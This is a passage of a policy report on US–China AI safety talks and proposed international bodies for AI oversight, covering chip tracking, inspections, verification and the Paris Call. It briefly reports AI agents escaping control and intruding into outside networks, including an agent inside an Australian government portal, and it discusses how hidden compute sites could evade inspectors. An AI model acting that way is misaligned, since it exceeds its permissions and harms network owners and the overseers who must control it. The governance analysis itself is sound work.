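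The gap on jailbreaks is too large to dismiss, even though a different jailbreak might have produced different figures. A business choosing a model for an agent would want to know about the gap. The evaluation also served a commercial purpose. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from the figures, but Chinese officials were bound to read them as advertising for American companies.

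CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, according to NIST. AISI found GLM-5.2 only months behind closed models in hacking, so the US government would be wrong to treat the DeepSeek results as evidence of a permanent lead.

CAISI can download and test a Chinese model only after its release, when anyone, including criminals, can use it, and it can't find out whether an unreleased version escaped during training. Chinese testers are worse off, because the leading American models are closed and their developers don't sell access in China. China therefore has more to learn than the United States from any exchange about unreleased models, and American critics of the talks have good reason to worry about this.

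### Whether to talk, and about what

The main reason for talks is the risk of accidents. An escaped agent can reach a Chinese network as easily as an Australian one, and neither government can tell at first whether a skilled intrusion is an accident or an attack. Tsinghua CISS cites OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for sustained communication. The two countries also face some of the same threats, such as criminals who use open models for fraud. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the September summit that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

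Sceptics worry about espionage. American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and a meeting of technical experts is a good place to learn what the other side can do. If a warning from Washington described the software flaw that an escaped agent had used, Chinese officials could also exploit that flaw against anyone who hadn't yet fixed it. The worry is reasonable, but the first alert could identify the affected machines, the time and a contact, and leave out how the agent got in. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes.

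Exchanging test methods is riskier than exchanging alerts, because some methods also help developers build stronger products. The two sides could begin with methods that the Network has already published. Bessent's plan to discuss testing before release goes further, and he hasn't explained what limits he would set.

Another objection is that the United States could lose its lead if Beijing used the talks to win limits on American developers or access to chips. Bessent has argued that Beijing is willing to talk because the United States is ahead. Chinese commentators claim the reverse, that Washington asked for talks because it fears losing, according to Asia Times (2026). Each view helps a government explain to its own public why it is talking to a rival. So far Washington has given up very little. Greer kept chips out of the talks, and the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced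 chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Chip export controls may be harder to keep out of the dialogue for long. Brookings lists them among the questions the dialogue still has to settle, along with open models and China's access to American models. A Chinese official can fairly ask why Beijing should help make American AI safer while Washington tries to slow down Chinese AI. The best answer is that China would receive warnings too, and that its own power stations are at risk.

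The objection about unverifiable promises is strongest for military AI. Neither country will let the other inspect its weapons software, and a system that waits for human approval in peacetime could be changed within minutes in wartime. Either army would take a serious risk if it gave up a useful weapon because of Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement, and neither has announced that it will. The agreement may still help inside each government, because an officer who objects to an autonomous system can now point to something the president accepted.

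An alert channel depends much less on trust. If China never sends a warning, the United States has lost little by setting up the channel, and if China sends a false one, American agencies can check their own networks before acting on it. The danger is that officials will treat silence as evidence that nothing has happened. They can avoid that by continuing to watch for intruders as if the channel didn't exist.

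The remaining gaps are fairly easy to fix. The two governments could agree on a list of reportable incidents, beginning with any AI agent that enters the other country's power, water, hospital or military networks without permission. They could name duty officers to cover the line around the clock, require a reply within an hour, and test the line every day. Washington could put its end in the State Department's risk reduction centre, which already has the staff and routines, and leave Bessent to negotiate the rules. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and the list would be short enough for them to approve there.

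## Proposals for a permanent international body

The US–China channel rests on two press statements, and either president could quickly abandon it. Since 2023, researchers have been designing a more durable arrangement, an international organisation with its own staff and rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible work among four institutions: one to build scientific agreement, one to set standards and perhaps check compliance, one to spread access to AI, and one to research safety. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), published a month later, proposes certifying whole countries, and other researchers have since drafted complete treaties. Nearly all of these proposals borrow from an existing organisation.

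### Inspection, as in nuclear energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their material. Inspectors then count and sample it, install seals and cameras, and return to check whether the amounts still match.

Nuclear inspectors don't have to trust a country's declaration, because nuclear material contains physical evidence of its history. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium of several ages, which showed that it had done so more than once. The International Atomic Energy Agency cited American satellite photographs and demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites, but North Korea refused.

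The IAEA cannot punish a country that refuses to comply. Its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that discovering secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

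Several authors want a similar agency for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson for the UN to convene one, with the United States and China negotiating at once so that a first version could exist by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only countries whose AI regulation the agency has certified could import advanced chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise of civilian nuclear technology.

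The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

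- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and any training run above 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Governments restrict research that would make general AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.
- Members respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and can go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

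The first rule would forbid any training run as large as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and was finished by January 2025. According to the proposal, no government is ready for this, and it suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Other proposals set much looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit on training, and these limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations.

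### What inspectors could check

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check themselves, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Most verification proposals therefore call for counting chips instead. Chips are the closest AI equivalent of plutonium, since frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive and hard to make.

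New chips are the easiest to track because few companies make them or the equipment they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An agency could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

It could then check roughly where the chip is without visiting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The paper suggests developing such methods for US export controls first, which would test them before any treaty depended on them.

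Finding out what a known chip is doing is harder but probably feasible. Inspectors could watch the site with cameras, measure its power use, record traffic between chips, and rerun parts of a training run to see whether they get the declared result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers many of these methods. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and falsifies its report on 1% of them. An inspector who reruns 300 segments chosen at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the falsified ones. However, rerunning segments requires the developer to expose training data and intermediate versions of its model, which are among its most valuable secrets.

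*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that inspectors could start visiting data centres now, although this would take many staff. It also cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, meant to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

Chips that a government has hidden are the biggest problem. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They also looked at how visible a site of each size would be. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

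| H100-equivalent chips | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9 to 10 months |

A site that looks like a supermarket from above could break the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues in a month. Sixteen chips would need about five years to do the same, which helps explain why the draft's limit is so low. However, no known method would reliably find a hundred chips in a container. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years.

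The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also depends on nobody trying to hide a site. If a government does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Counting chips misses some dangers. An inspector can't see a copied file of model weights or a better training algorithm in a researcher's head, and a training run below the limit may still produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would monitor research through interviews, whistleblowers and spying, which they think could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved what models did once they existed. Counting every chip OpenAI used would not have revealed that OpenAI's agent was inside an Australian government portal.

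### Shared research, as in particle physics

Twelve countries founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, pooling their money to build machines that none could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly according to national income and have one vote each. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. The United States isn't a member, but it contributed $531 million to CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, and American national laboratories built some of the magnets.

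Ho and colleagues propose an "AI Safety Project" whose researchers would work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would have large computers, its own engineers and access to companies' models. The argument for sharing the cost is that every country benefits from safety research whether or not it pays, so each is tempted to spend too little.

The paper identifies two main difficulties. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models, where they may do better work, so the paper suggests joint appointments. Companies may also refuse to hand over models that a visiting scientist could copy. The paper responds that much testing requires only the ability to query a model, and that researchers who study a model's inner workings can often use an older one.

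The second difficulty seems more serious. CERN can publish everything because nobody can steal or sell what it discovers. An AI laboratory would have to keep its best models and some of its findings secret from its own members. Like AISI, it would also depend on companies that could withdraw at any time.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes much further and proposes moving frontier training into a joint project of the United States and its allies. That would solve the problem of access, but American companies would have to give up their main business to a government project.

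### A standards club, as in banking

In June 1974 German regulators closed a bank called Herstatt at the end of the German working day, while New York was still open. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and were waiting for dollars that never came. The central banks of ten large economies responded by setting up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no legal powers. Its members, central banks and bank regulators now from 28 jurisdictions, agree on minimum standards and then write them into their own countries' rules. In 1988, for example, they agreed that a bank should fund at least 8% of its risk-adjusted assets with capital, money that can absorb losses. Since 2012, teams of regulators from other countries have checked each member's rules and published a grade. In 2014 they graded the European Union's rules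 "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU paid no fine.

Ho and colleagues come closest to proposing such a club for AI. They expect like-minded countries to form "governance clubs", which can decide faster than a body open to everyone. Their financial example is the Financial Action Task Force, rather than the Basel Committee. The task force sets standards against money laundering that many non-members also adopt. They warn that countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later.

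An AI club might agree, for instance, that every frontier model must go through the same hacking test, with the same number of attempts, before release. The Network already does some of the technical work, but most of its members can't make a standard binding. The EU AI Office and South Korea's science ministry could take part as regulators. CAISI can't write binding rules for AI developers, unlike the American members of the Basel Committee, such as the Federal Reserve, which can write them for banks.

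### Certifying countries, as in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits governments to see whether they can supervise their own airlines. It can't ground an aircraft, but other governments may penalize a country that falls short by keeping out its airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration itself checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's rating because the Mexican regulator didn't meet them. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the agency restored the rating in September 2023. Because the restriction fell on the airlines, they had a strong reason to press their government for better regulation.

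Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify that a country had adopted common standards and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. National regulators would oversee the companies, so developers wouldn't have to reveal their secrets to international inspectors. Countries with few experts could ask the organization to inspect companies for them.

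To be certified, a country would have to write these trade penalties into its own law. The penalties would then apply to a violator automatically unless governments agreed to stop them. This matters because governments usually have to agree before punishing a violator, and they often don't.

The certification proposal assumes that the leading AI countries will already have licensing or something close to it, which looked likely in 2023. The United States now has neither. Honest auditors would probably have to fail the United States, whose companies build most frontier models, and certified countries would then have to shut out Claude and GPT. More likely, the auditors would find an excuse to pass it, which would make certification much less meaningful.

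Aircraft are also easier to trace than the use of an AI model. Each aircraft carries the mark of the country that registered it, but a customs officer inspecting a gearbox can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it.

### What Washington would have to do

| Design | Legal authority | Secure sharing | Laboratories and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Probably a treaty, plus a law admitting inspectors to private data centres | Ways to check computing without exposing weights or customers' data | Laboratories build sensors and train inspectors, and intelligence agencies look for hidden sites |
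| Shared research | An agreement and money from Congress | Developers' consent and graded access to models | Energy Department laboratories lend computers and staff, and intelligence agencies help with security |
| Standards club | A federal regulator that can write binding rules | Confidential exchanges between regulators | Laboratories and the NSA help design tests that foreign regulators may see |
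| Country certification | A federal law on frontier AI and powers to restrict trade | Access to the regulator's files | Laboratories test models for the regulator, and intelligence agencies report evasion |

A treaty needs support from two-thirds of voting senators. Trager and colleagues note that their plan could work without one because each country would act under its own trade law, but Congress would still have to create the regulator.

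Nuclear inspections show how long such an agreement can take and what the United States tends to ask for. In 1998 it signed a protocol giving the IAEA wider access, but the protocol didn't take effect until 2009. As a nuclear power, it accepted inspections voluntarily and kept the right to exclude inspectors from any place or information on national security grounds. If it demanded the same exemption for AI, China would too, and both countries' military computers would be closed to inspectors.

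The US national laboratories are better prepared for international inspections of AI data centres than the legal framework is. Los Alamos has trained IAEA inspectors for decades, and the skills needed to design tamper-proof seals for uranium stores would also be useful in data centres.

Inspectors from an international AI agency would need help from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, but sharing a tip can expose its source, and the tip can be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States insisted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors found no evidence of this and showed that some of the documents behind the claim were forgeries. An AI agency would need enough analysts of its own to check intelligence from governments such as the United States and China, and to tell them when it was wrong.

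### Steps so far at the UN

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would assess the evidence on AI much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

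In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses wouldn't solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

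Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. None of these steps gives the UN access to a model or a data centre.

### The Paris Call

A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November, at the invitation of President Emmanuel Macron. About 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government and leaders of AI companies, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The resulting declaration, the Paris Call, contains these main promises:

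- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with help from existing groups such as the Network.
- They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a shared public collection of them.
- Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and will be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
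- Everyone will work on faster warnings of serious incidents.
- Governments will give whistleblowers a safe and confidential way to report dangers.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, but the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the first. Neither list includes the United States, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Google, Meta or xAI.

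The French group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text supports this complaint, since it sets no deadlines and promises only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Signers commit to comply strictly with the safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but no federal authority in the United States sets binding standards for frontier models. Signers also promise independent testing only where it is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI could probably withhold a model from AISI again if the White House asked.

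Three leading American companies signed a text that their government hadn't, which suggests that they want some common rules abroad or see little risk in saying so. Britain plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That could bring the United States and China into the discussion, since both are members.

### Objections and replies

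Critics have good reason to call international bodies too slow for AI. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, which was quick for diplomacy. If a company replaces its best model every three months, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, it will release about sixteen in four years. The Basel Committee on banking supervision is slow even though it avoids treaties. American regulators didn't propose their version of its 2017 standards until 2023, and then had to rework it after banks objected.

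Ho and colleagues suggest working with faster expert groups and letting a few frontier countries handle urgent risks first. Trager and colleagues think governments could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit and leave the standards until later. A body could also let its technical staff update tests without a new vote by every member. These measures would work well for a body that sets standards, but they don't help much with inspections, because countries won't admit foreign inspectors until they have negotiated exactly what the inspectors may see.

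The most influential objection in Washington is that the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would do this and could expose sensitive information. A limit on training would most restrict the country with the most chips, while Chinese engineers caught up by improving their algorithms. They reply that the lead is short and that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. They would limit research as well as computing, and they believe that racing to superintelligence could kill everyone, in which case it doesn't matter who is ahead. An official who thinks that risk is tiny has little reason to give up the lead. The other three designs threaten the lead much less because none of them needs a cap on training.

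Countries might sign a limit more readily if it gave them a way out. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) found that none of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would decide the conditions for relaxing the limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave early with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This protects a country only if it notices a rival's construction site soon after work begins.

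Cheating worries people who would otherwise support a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. If one side stops training and the other continues in secret, the honest side may lose more than it would have in an open race. Defenders of a treaty can answer that the convention had no inspectors, and that governments would keep spying on each other as well as relying on the agency. A government that cheated would also have to hide its chips, its electricity use and many skilled staff for years. That argument is fairly convincing for sites of 100,000 chips, but it gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient, so a treaty signed in 2030 would be harder to verify than one signed now.

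The last objection is that a few powerful countries or companies would run the body for their own benefit. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would start with two members, the United States and China, whose decisions would restrict research everywhere. Companies employ most of the experts, so they could end up writing the standards they must meet. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

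Powerful countries won't join an international body they can't influence, and without them it would have few frontier models to oversee. For this reason, the IAEA reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues want a board that also includes countries without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society. They point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic groups equal votes. But they also warn that some governments might use their membership to learn developers' secrets, as some are thought to have done at the IAEA. Broad membership would make the body fairer, but this risk would give the United States another reason to stay out.
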